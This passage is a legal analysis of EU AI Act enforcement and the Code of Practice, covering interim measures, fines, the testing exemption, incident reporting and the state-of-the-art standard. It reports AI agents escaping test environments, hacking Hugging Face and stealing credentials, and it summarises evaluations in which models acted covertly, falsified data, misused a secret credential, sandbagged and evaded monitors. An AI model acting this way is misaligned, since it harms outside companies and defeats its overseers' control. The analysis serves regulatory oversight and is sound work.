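### Interim measures and their doubtful legal basis

An evaluation can take months, and the Commission may think the agent is too dangerous to leave on the market in the meantime. Under Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation, it may order interim measures before opening proceedings, including preventing a model from being made available. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a "prima facie finding of an infringement", which means that the evidence points to an infringement before a full investigation.

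The Code helps a signatory more here than against point (b) of Article 93(1), because the Commission has to find at least an apparent breach. Our company can use its test records to show that it assessed the risk and acted on the results. But it may have very little time to do so, and the Commission will be deciding on incomplete evidence.

It is unclear whether the Commission was entitled to give itself this power. It adopted the procedural regulation under Article 92(6) of the Act, which covers arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6), which covers "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. An order that keeps a product off the market is not an evaluation, and it is hard to describe as a safeguard for the company that receives it. The Court held in *Parliament v Commission* that an implementing act may add detail to a law but not supplement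 it. The EU's lawmakers gave the Commission a similar power over online platforms by writing it into the DSA itself, in Article 70.

The Commission has a reasonable defence in *Camera Care* (792/79 R, 1980), where the Court of Justice accepted that it could order interim measures in competition cases without any express power, because its final decisions might otherwise come too late to be effective. It can also point to Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, which is written on the assumption that an authority may act urgently without a hearing. Article 5(3) borrows some of that article's wording.

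But in *Ford* (228/82 and 229/82, 1984), the Court annulled an interim order that went beyond what the final decision could have contained. A decision under Article 101 can only impose a fine. To justify an interim order keeping a model off the market, the Commission would therefore have to rely on its power to request a restriction under Article 93(1)(c), which is not one of the two provisions on which it based the regulation. A court could uphold or annul such an order, so the Commission would be safer using Article 93 directly where it has time.

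The published reaction to the draft was mostly favourable. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed it on behalf of the Future of Life Institute as providing "much-needed legal certainty" and made seven recommendations for securing rigorous independent evaluations and effective enforcement. His introduction raises no doubt about interim measures. According to the regulation's recitals, the committee of member-state representatives also gave a favourable opinion, but that can't supply a missing legal basis.

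No provider appears to have publicly challenged Article 5(3), and there are no reports that the Commission has used it. A company that received an interim order could ask the EU courts to annul it and argue in the same case, under Article 277 TFEU, that Article 5(3) is invalid. Article 101(1) does not list disobeying an interim measure among the grounds for a fine, but ignoring the order would still be reckless for a company already suspected of an infringement.

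| What the Commission does | Does it need a breach? | What adherence to the Code is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Requests information | No | The documents are ready, but the Commission knows what to ask for |
| Evaluates the model | No | Full answers may remove the first ground, but not the second |
| Requests compliance with Articles 53 and 54 | In effect, yes | Good evidence on the duties the Code covers |
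| Requests risk mitigation | No, but it needs an evaluation and a serious, substantiated concern | Helps only in arguing about what is necessary |
| Requests restriction, withdrawal or recall | Unclear | Helps against an alleged breach, much less against a serious risk |
| Orders interim measures | An apparent one | Evidence against the apparent breach |
| Fines the company | Yes, or a failure to cooperate | Evidence against a breach, and possible credit in the amount |

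### The procedure before a fine

If the Commission wants to fine a signatory, it opens proceedings and later sends the signatory its preliminary findings. The signatory then has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes that contain only evidence. Before the deadline expires, the signatory can ask for more time, but the Commission may refuse if an extension would harm the investigation.

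Three weeks is a short time for a dispute about how a model behaves. The company has no right to see the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings. Even then, some documents may be available unredacted only to its outside lawyers and technical experts, who are not allowed to share the contents with the company. A signatory that has kept the records it promised will find the deadline easier to meet than a company that has to reconstruct its decisions from old emails.

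The Commission must also find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. If it finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings by decision, but it can reopen them on the same grounds as proceedings closed after binding commitments.

### The maximum fine

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million.

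| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | 3% |

Relative to its size, our company therefore faces a maximum fine two and a half times that of a company with a turnover of €40 billion. Article 99(6), which covers other fines under the Act, caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 has no such rule. A small signatory has to rely on the requirement that fines be proportionate and on any credit the Commission gives for its commitments under the Code.

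The maximum fine is the same whether a company has infringed the Act, given a misleading answer, refused access to its model or ignored a requested measure. The amended text of Article 101(1) published by the European Commission has no lower tier, although Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for companies that refuse information or access. Those figures match Article 99(5), which concerns incorrect information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems. For a signatory with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine for withholding test results is €1.2 billion, not €400 million.

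### How long the Commission has

The Commission may impose a fine within five years of the conduct, or of the day it ended if it was continuous or repeated. Any step in the Commission's investigation restarts the five-year period, including a request for information, a request for access to the model or an invitation to a structured dialogue. The total period cannot exceed ten years unless court proceedings extend it.

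If our company's infringement ended on 1 March 2027, the Commission would normally have until March 2032. A request for information in February 2031 would extend that to February 2036, and further steps could extend it to March 2037 at the latest. A signatory should therefore keep its test results and risk decisions for at least ten years after it stops selling a model. The people who ran the tests will probably have left by the time the Commission acts, so these records may be the signatory's only evidence of what it knew in 2027.

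## Whether the duties reach models still being tested

The Commission can use its powers only where the AI Act applies, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. The first real dispute about signatories is about this question. The developer has the better argument if the model is entirely new, but the Commission does if the developer already sells the model, or an earlier version of it, in the EU. Signatories have also promised in the Code to manage risks before release, which goes further than the Act requires.

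### The incidents

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models left OpenAI's testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. ECO reports that there were more than 700 agents, and DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that they stole data and passwords. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside companies during cybersecurity tests, according to The Indian Express.

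The dispute could spread to other developers. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen, in a speech on 9 October, also mentioned loss-of-control incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent model evaluators.

### The Commission's questions

On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about the incidents before they became public, and that the Commission might follow up more formally. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August.

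In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over the hacking. Constantin (2026), summarising that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, wrote that the AI Office had sent formal requests after judging the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. These were probably the August requests, because Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring, as the August requests did. She had also confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among about ten companies that had received questions on safety, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

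The AI Office followed with questions about the incidents themselves on 6 November. The Scientific Panel contributed some of them, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and safety and security practices. It also asked which models were responsible, as DN reports, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

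Two of these questions bear directly on the legal dispute. The Act treats a model that is already on sale differently from one that isn't, so the Commission needs to know which models escaped. It also needs to know about effects in the EU, because its public argument for applying the Act depends on them. By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a finding that either company broke the Act.

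### The exemption in Article 2(8)

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity on AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Other EU laws still apply to such work. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Both provisions therefore seem to put an unreleased model that a company is only testing outside the Act.

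Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, relies on this exemption. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He thinks lawmakers never foresaw agents escaping during tests, and that it would be a stretch to say a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes.

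The Act's definitions support him. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke in. The term "putting into service" wouldn't help the Commission much either, because the Act defines it only for AI systems, and the duties in Articles 53 and 55 concern models.

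But the exemption covers only what happens before a model reaches the market. If a company sells a model in the EU and later runs a new security test on it, the test is not exempt, even if the company uses the same test environment as before release. Scannell's argument therefore depends on whether the models that escaped were already on sale, which neither he nor the Commission has publicly established.

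### The Commission's reply

An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different answer. The official said "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. According to Bot Mutiny, Euronews noted that Hugging Face operates worldwide and that the incident affected customers in the EU.

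This is a sensible policy but a weak reading of the Act. The Commission has to show both that the testing exemption no longer applied and that the Act covers the provider, and an impact on the EU market establishes at most one of these. It can argue that the exemption ended when the agents left the test environment, because breaking into another company was not part of the test. The EU courts generally interpret exceptions narrowly, which would help that argument. But Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, and damaging a company with European customers does not amount to placing a model there.

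The virus comparison doesn't fill this gap. A laboratory that lets a virus escape can be punished under biosafety rules because those rules already applied inside it. Article 2(8), however, excludes pre-release testing from the AI Act and leaves the matter to other laws, such as those on computer crime.

The Commission could look for support in two other provisions:

- Article 2(1)(c) covers providers outside the EU if the output of their AI system "is used in the Union". This refers to systems and not models, and a company whose computers an agent has attacked is hardly using the agent's output.
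- Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment, carried out to gather data on how a system performs. A developer that deliberately let an agent loose on the open internet might be doing that, but a developer whose agent got out by accident was trying to do the opposite.

### Risks that stem from development

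Article 55(1)(b) gives the Commission a better argument, because the systemic risks it covers include those that stem from a model's development. Under Recital 115, a provider should likewise report a serious incident caused by the development or use of a model. These references to development would be hard to explain if the Act did not cover development at all.

There is also good evidence that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announces a brief on the Hugging Face incident, written by 40 experts under a UN mandate. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it all came together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel doesn't discuss the AI Act.

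A company's lawyer could reply that Article 55(1)(b) determines what a provider must do once the Act applies, and that Article 2(8) determines when it applies. The word "development" would still have a purpose, because a provider must have dealt with the risks from a model's development by the time it releases the model, and because companies go on developing models after release. This is the more natural way to fit the two provisions together. Under this reading, a company that releases a model is still responsible for a badly run test before release, but it has no duty under Article 55 if it abandons the model instead.

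The Commission's guidelines narrow the exemption in practice. They treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, the first and usually the longest stage of training. Anything the provider later builds from that run, before or after release, counts as the same model. If a company sells a model in the EU and then trains it further to make it better at finding software flaws, the Commission would regard the improved version as already on the market, so testing it would not be exempt.

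This is a much stronger basis for enforcement than the effects on Hugging Face's customers, because it doesn't depend on where the damage happened. The large developers release models often and commonly build several versions on the same pre-training run. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and a company could argue that a version with very different capabilities is a different model. It could also point out that Article 2(8) refers to testing but not to pre-training runs.

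The guidelines also count a model as placed on the market if its provider uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A company that uses an unreleased model to write code for its commercial products could therefore come under the Act before it launches the model. Testing alone would not normally bring it under the Act. Recital 97 says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties, but a recital cannot override the exemption in Article 2(8).

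| Model under test | Does Article 55 apply during the test? |
|---|---|
| A model already on sale in the EU | Yes |
| A new version built on the same pre-training run as a model on sale | Yes, if the courts accept the guidelines |
| An unreleased model that the company already uses to provide its products | Probably |
| An entirely new model that the company later releases in the EU | Probably not, but the company must have dealt with the risks by the time of release |
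| An entirely new model that the company never releases in the EU | Probably not |

The last row shows a gap in Article 55. A developer may keep a model off the market because it is too dangerous to sell, and the article would then not apply to the tests in which the model is most likely to do damage.

Even where the exemption applies, the Commission can still ask questions under Article 91, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the EU market. If a company's test environment failed to contain one model, the Commission has good reason to ask how the company assesses the risks of the models it sells. A company that refused to answer because the test was exempt would take a considerable risk, since the Commission may need the answer to know whether the exemption applies.

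Both sets of incidents took place before 2 August 2026, so the Commission's own guidelines would make it hard to justify a fine for the break-ins alone. The Commission could more easily pursue a company that kept using the same weak safeguards in September.

### What signatories have promised to do before release

The Code's safety and security chapter applies to a model's whole lifecycle, and its opening principles expressly include development before release. A signatory must confirm its Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has systemic risk, and no later than two weeks before releasing the model. During development, it must also run lighter tests at points chosen in advance, for example whenever training has used a certain amount of computing power.

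Commitment 4 goes furthest, because a signatory agrees to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If an agent escapes from a test and attacks another company, the signatory should therefore reconsider whether to keep developing the model, as well as whether to sell it. Article 55 does not mention stopping development.

The Code is less clear about the escape itself. The measures against theft in Commitment 6 extend to a model that tries to copy its own parameters out of the company's systems, but an agent that attacks Hugging Face while its parameters stay on OpenAI's servers hasn't stolen anything from OpenAI. Commitment 5, on safety mitigations, fits better, but it leaves the signatory to choose measures appropriate to the risk, so the Commission would have to show that the test environment's isolation was inadequate,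 not just that it failed.

These promises don't extend the Act's scope, so a signatory that breaks Commitment 4 while testing an exempt model has not infringed Article 55. It might also object to the AI Office checking its adherence at that stage, because the Office's monitoring power comes from the Act, which doesn't apply to exempt testing. That objection would be awkward for a company that had voluntarily agreed to manage risks during development, and would give the Office a reason to withdraw the extra trust it offers signatories.

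The broken promise could matter more after release, when the signatory must show that it dealt with the risks from the model's development. Its main evidence would be its adherence to the Code. Records showing that it ignored an escape and carried on would help the Commission's case. The Commission would have no such promise to cite against Meta, which did not sign the Code.

### Reporting a serious incident

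Signing makes the clearest difference to incident reporting. The Act's reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) has no fixed deadline, and Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by a list of resulting harms, which does not include a cybersecurity breach itself. The Code's Commitment 9 applies throughout a model's lifecycle, sets a deadline for each kind of incident and explicitly covers cybersecurity breaches.

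| What happened | In the Act's definition? | Deadline for a signatory's first report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | Only if it leads to another harm on the list | 5 days |
| A death | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Yes | 15 days |

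The time limit starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved. The signatory then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

The theft of data and passwords from Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI had probably promised to report such a breach within five days. Under the Act alone, OpenAI could argue that the theft did no serious harm to property and infringed no obligation protecting fundamental rights. That argument would be weaker if the agents took personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. A signatory might also argue that the Code only sets deadlines for incidents that already meet the Act's definition. But the separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches suggests that the Code's drafters regarded them as serious incidents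 in their own right.

There is no public evidence that either company missed a deadline. According to ECO, Virkkunen confirmed in Lisbon that both had reported incidents to the AI Office. She also said that companies must always report an incident, but Article 55(1)(c) of the Act covers only serious ones. The Commission has not published the reports or said whether they contained all the information the Code specifies, such as the chain of events and an analysis of the cause.

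Her main complaint was that the Commission lacked a complete picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press, and the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The reporting deadline begins only when a signatory learns of its model's involvement, so a signatory that doesn't know can't miss it. But Article 55(1)(c) also requires providers to "keep track of" serious incidents involving models covered by the Act, and under the Code signatories look for them in outside sources such as police and media reports. A signatory that failed for weeks to notice its agents attacking another company could therefore breach its commitment even if it reported the attack on the day it found out.

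## What the state of the art demands when alignment cannot be verified

A signatory of the Code's safety and security chapter promises to release a model only after determining that its systemic risks are acceptable. For loss of control, that depends partly on whether the model is aligned, which no available test can establish. The Act and the Code both require tests that meet the state of the art, and a signatory can satisfy that requirement even if the results are inconclusive. But to release the model, the signatory still needs some other reason to consider the risk acceptable, such as good evidence that the model is too weak to escape human control, or safeguards that would work even if the model were misaligned.

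### Where the Act and the Code use the phrase

In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, Article 55 uses "state of the art" only once, in the duty to evaluate models under Article 55(1)(a). The phrase does not appear in the other three duties, which cover systemic risks, serious incidents and cybersecurity.

The safety and security chapter uses it far more often. In the full text, as published in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, it appears in these places:

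| Place in the chapter | What the phrase applies to |
|---|---|
| Recital (a) | Appropriate measures in general, which will "often" have to meet it unless a less advanced method conclusively rules out the risk |
| Recital (f) | The aim of encouraging signatories to advance safety methods |
| Commitment 1, Measures 1.1 and 1.3 | The Safety and Security Framework, both when the company writes it and when it updates it |
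| Measure 3.2 | Model evaluations |
| Measures 3.3 and 3.4 | Methods for modelling a risk and estimating its probability and severity |
| Measure 3.5 | Techniques for tracing a model's outputs, as one example of monitoring after release |
| Measures 7.5 and 7.6 | Advances that the company must report, or that may require a new report on the model |
| Measure 10.1 | Records of why the company chose a particular method |
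| Appendix 2.2 | Benchmarks for showing that a model is as safe as an earlier one |
| Appendix 3.2 | Techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities and minimising deception during tests |
| Appendix 3.3 | Techniques for checking whether safety mitigations work |
| Glossary | The definitions of the phrase itself and of "appropriate" |

Commitments 4 and 5, on accepting and mitigating risk, don't use the phrase "state of the art". Safety mitigations must instead be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative measures. So a signatory's tests must at least meet the state of the art, but the state of the art doesn't cap its safeguards.

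### The standard is what research makes possible

The glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as best at a given time. The standard is therefore what research makes possible, even if no company does it yet. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, likewise reads Commitment 1 as requiring developers to "meet and exceed" best practice.

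The difference between best practice and the state of the art matters because so few companies define best practice. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk, according to a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text. If those companies all settled on weak tests for deception when a university had published a better one, the weak tests would be best practice but not the state of the art.

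A signatory can still argue about what counts as state of the art. A method that detects deception in a small model in a laboratory may not work on a much larger one, so the signatory could reasonably say that it isn't yet relevant to its model. Since Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a justification for the methods they rely on, it would be sensible to record why they rejected a promising alternative.

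The Act may demand less than the Code. Article 55(1)(a) refers to "standardised" protocols and tools, and a method published last month is unlikely to be standardised, so a provider that never signed could argue that it only had to use established tests. A signatory has promised evaluations that are at least state-of-the-art, and that promise is not limited to standardised methods. The Code's glossary defines the state of the art but the Act does not, so the glossary does not settle what Article 55 means, although the Commission would probably consult it.

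The standard also changes over time. The chapter mostly leaves the choice of test to the company, although some descriptions of it could suggest a fixed list. The European Commission says it outlines "concrete state-of-the-art practices", and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it a minimum standard of practice. Signatories recognise in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge". A signatory that repeats its 2025 tests in 2027 breaks Measure 3.2 if researchers have developed clearly better ones by then.

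### From identifying loss of control to testing for it

Appendix 1.4 lists loss of control as one of four specified risks that every signatory must identify. It names possible causes, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The signatory must then write scenarios, one of which might describe an agent that copies itself to a rented server after learning that its developer plans to replace it.

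Evaluations must cover both the model's capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do). Alignment concerns propensities, which in the chapter's list include misalignment with human intent, power-seeking, lawlessness and collusion with other models. Propensity tests are harder to interpret because a model that behaves well in a test may not do so elsewhere.

The drafters foresaw part of this difficulty. The glossary's definition of deception covers a model deliberately underperforming when it detects an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. Under Appendix 3.2, a signatory must use techniques that "minimise the risk" of deception during tests, a duty it can meet even if some risk remains.

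Appendix 3.1 is harder to satisfy, because a signatory must ensure that its evaluations have "external validity", meaning that the results are a good proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. They aren't if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. However, under the glossary, a signatory can demonstrate external validity by, for example, documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. Describing those differences frankly might therefore be enough, even though it doesn't remove them.

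Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is as safe as one that has already been through the full process. The second applies if the company searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone qualified. The company may then proceed, but it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators also need enough time, and Appendix 3.4 gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

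Outside scrutiny continues after release under Measure 3.5, which requires a signatory to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. The signatory normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This could matter a good deal for alignment, since researchers may find behaviours months after release that nobody initially thought to look for.

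### From the test results to a decision

The signatory next estimates the probability and severity of harm, and a label such as "moderate" can be enough. It then determines whether the risk is acceptable. The chapter doesn't define "acceptable", so each signatory sets its own criteria in its Framework and must justify them.

For loss of control, the company must express those criteria as measurable tiers of risk defined by capabilities, and it may also include propensities. This partly avoids the problem of unverifiable alignment, because a company can place a model in a low tier by showing that it can't copy itself or work unsupervised for long, without proving anything about its aims. This argument gets weaker as models get more capable.

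Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin that allows for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, the tests having underestimated its capabilities, or the mitigations failing. The chapter gives no figure for the margin. A company might, for example, treat a model as having reached a tier when its score is still a fifth below the threshold.

If the risks aren't acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the signatory to add mitigations, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment. The same applies if the signatory can reasonably foresee that an acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable.

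The signatory explains its decision in a Model Report, which the AI Office must normally receive by the time of release. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days after an interim one. It must include:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
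- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the safety mitigations and their limitations.

The AI Office can question the report, but nothing in the chapter makes the release depend on its approval.

Most of these steps are procedures that a company can complete whatever it finds:

| Step | Procedure or result? |
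|---|---|
| Identify loss of control and write scenarios | Procedure |
| Evaluate capabilities and propensities | Procedure, but the evaluations must be rigorous and at least state-of-the-art |
| Involve external evaluators | Procedure, with two exceptions |
| Estimate the risk and set tiers and a margin | Procedure, but the company must justify how its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable |
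| Implement safety mitigations | Result: they must be sufficiently robust and keep the risk acceptable |
| Decide whether to proceed | Result: the company must have determined that the risk is acceptable |
| Send the Model Report | Procedure |

### What current tests can establish

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, published an experiment on training models not to act covertly. Covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often identified the situation as a test. The researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer, and they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, also warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

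The problem remained a year later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which publicly describes how the company and outside evaluators tested its newest model, contains two results that are hard to reconcile if one treats a test score as a measure of alignment. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target that they were not supposed to attack. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the easier target in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did.

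The UK's AI Security Institute then tested Astra on simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra tried to attack targets outside the exercise, for example by inserting malicious code into open-source software. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the Institute could not tell whether it would do the same in reality. The same uncertainty would make a good result less reassuring.

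Apollo also tested Astra and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest reasoning setting, however, Astra showed awareness that it was being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment, given this awareness and the short time Apollo had for testing.

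Apollo had three days with the model and could read its reasoning on two of them. That is far less than the 20 business days in Appendix 3.4 of the Code, which OpenAI has signed. The AI Office would have good reason to ask OpenAI about the difference, but it doesn't prove a breach. The 20 days are an example and include time for designing tests and analysing results, and OpenAI may have relied on other evaluators to fulfil the commitment.

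Even if a model cannot tell that it is being tested, a clean result does not rule out misbehaviour. Suppose a company runs 1,000 independent tests and sees none. It can then be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 incidents a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, 0.3% is not a reliable upper limit for real use.

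OpenAI tried to get closer to real use by replaying 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to coding agents. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had expressed awareness of being evaluated. This is the best evidence in the card that the improvement is real, although a model could recognise a test without saying so. However, the result only compares Astra with its predecessor, and the Code requires a signatory to determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In one of the 34 cases, Astra extracted a secret credential and used it to read private messages without permission.

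Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected when OpenAI instructed it to, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra can evade it, not that it tends to. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text.

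*GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on LessWrong, is more sceptical. It argues that some of OpenAI's claims, including those about hidden reasoning, are unjustified, and that some of the apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. A model that had learned to look good in tests would also score better than its predecessor. OpenAI accepts much of this point. Six days after the release, it added to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

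Measure 7.5 of the Code gives a model's less legible reasoning as an example of what the AI Office may need to be told about, because it affects whether safety mitigations work. OpenAI's Model Report on Astra isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how OpenAI addressed this in the report.

### If the best available test is inconclusive

On one reading of the Code, a signatory has done enough once it has run the best available tests and reported the results honestly. Measure 3.2 requires it to "conduct" evaluations but does not require a particular result. It need only minimise deception in tests, and it can proceed without external evaluators if it accounts for the extra uncertainty. It must also describe the limitations of its mitigations, which suggests that models with imperfect mitigations can reach the market.

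The practical argument for this reading is that the Code would otherwise outlaw every advanced model it was written for, which would make it useless. The chairs' statement names OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models the rules cover, and nobody could have proved that any of them was aligned.

The stricter reading starts from Measure 4.2, under which a signatory may "only proceed" if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. A signatory that doesn't know whether a risk is acceptable has not determined that it is, so uncertainty counts against release. The safety margin supports this reading, since it must account for the possibility that tests underestimate a model. Recital (i) also calls for interpreting the chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle where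 scientific data are lacking, but it spells out a consequence only for how signatories identify risks, so its support for this reading is limited.

The stricter reading is better on the decision to release and the more lenient one on testing, and they can be combined because the chapter treats these as separate steps. A signatory that ran the best available tests has kept its promise under Measure 3.2, whatever the results. It must still reach a reasoned conclusion under Measure 4.2, and inconclusive tests alone can't supply one. But it doesn't have to prove that the model is aligned, because a risk can be acceptable without being zero and there are other grounds for finding it acceptable.

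Suppose a company develops an assistant that loses track of any task after a few minutes. Its engineers train a copy to escape from a test environment, and the copy fails every time. Tests of the assistant's propensities are inconclusive, but the company can reasonably determine that the risk of losing control of it is acceptable, because it seems unable to do much harm even if it is misaligned.

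Two years later, the same company has an agent that works alone for days and can control what it writes in its reasoning. Its propensity tests are just as inconclusive, but the company can no longer argue that the agent is too weak, so it needs mitigations that would work even if the agent were misaligned. It could restrict the agent's tools, offer it only to vetted customers at first, and use a separate system to check the agent's actions and block dangerous ones. It would then test these safeguards by instructing the agent to defeat them. If the agent succeeds, the company has to strengthen the safeguards or withhold the agent. If the agent fails despite a serious attempt, the company has a defensible reason to release it.

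OpenAI's results with Astra are useful because they show how far monitoring can be trusted against a model that is trying to evade it. They also make it awkward that OpenAI's system card describes the model's underlying alignment as the main lever for avoiding harm from misalignment, and monitoring as an additional layer. That may be sound engineering, but a justification that depended mainly on alignment would be the hardest kind to defend under Measure 4.2, because tests can't establish that a model is aligned. OpenAI's Model Report may well rely on other grounds.

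In its 1978 *Kalkar* decision, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court distinguished the state of technology from the stricter "state of science and technology" that applied to nuclear power stations. Under the stricter standard, the authorities could not grant a licence if the precautions that scientists considered necessary were not yet technically possible. The decision has no authority over the AI Act or the Code, but Measure 4.2 has a similar effect. The signatory has promised not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable without a safeguard that nobody can yet build.

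A major difference is that a public authority granted the licence in Germany, while a signatory of the Code judges its own model by its own criteria. Two companies could both follow the procedure and reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The AI Office could object that a company's criteria were too lax for a state-of-the-art Framework, or that its reasons did not support its conclusion. It would have more difficulty showing that a company broke the Code if the company had reasoned carefully and the Office merely disagreed with its conclusion.

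If a test can't rule out misalignment, the provider must still mitigate the risk, because Article 55(1)(b) covers "possible" systemic risks. The provider can't assume that a state-of-the-art test will satisfy this duty, since Article 55 refers to the state of the art only in paragraph (1)(a). However, Article 55 itself doesn't make release depend on a finding that the risk is acceptable.

How much mitigation the Act then requires is less certain. Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) concerns the new ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Under that recital, preventive measures are adequate if they align with the state of the art and also "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. The lawmakers could have required a demonstrable reduction in risk under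 Article 55(1)(b) as well, but they left its wording unchanged, so a provider could argue that the Act requires a serious effort to reduce the risk, not proof that the effort worked. The argument has some force, but a recital about a different prohibition, written two years after Article 55, is limited evidence of what "mitigate" means in that article.

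## Whether following the state of the art protects a signatory

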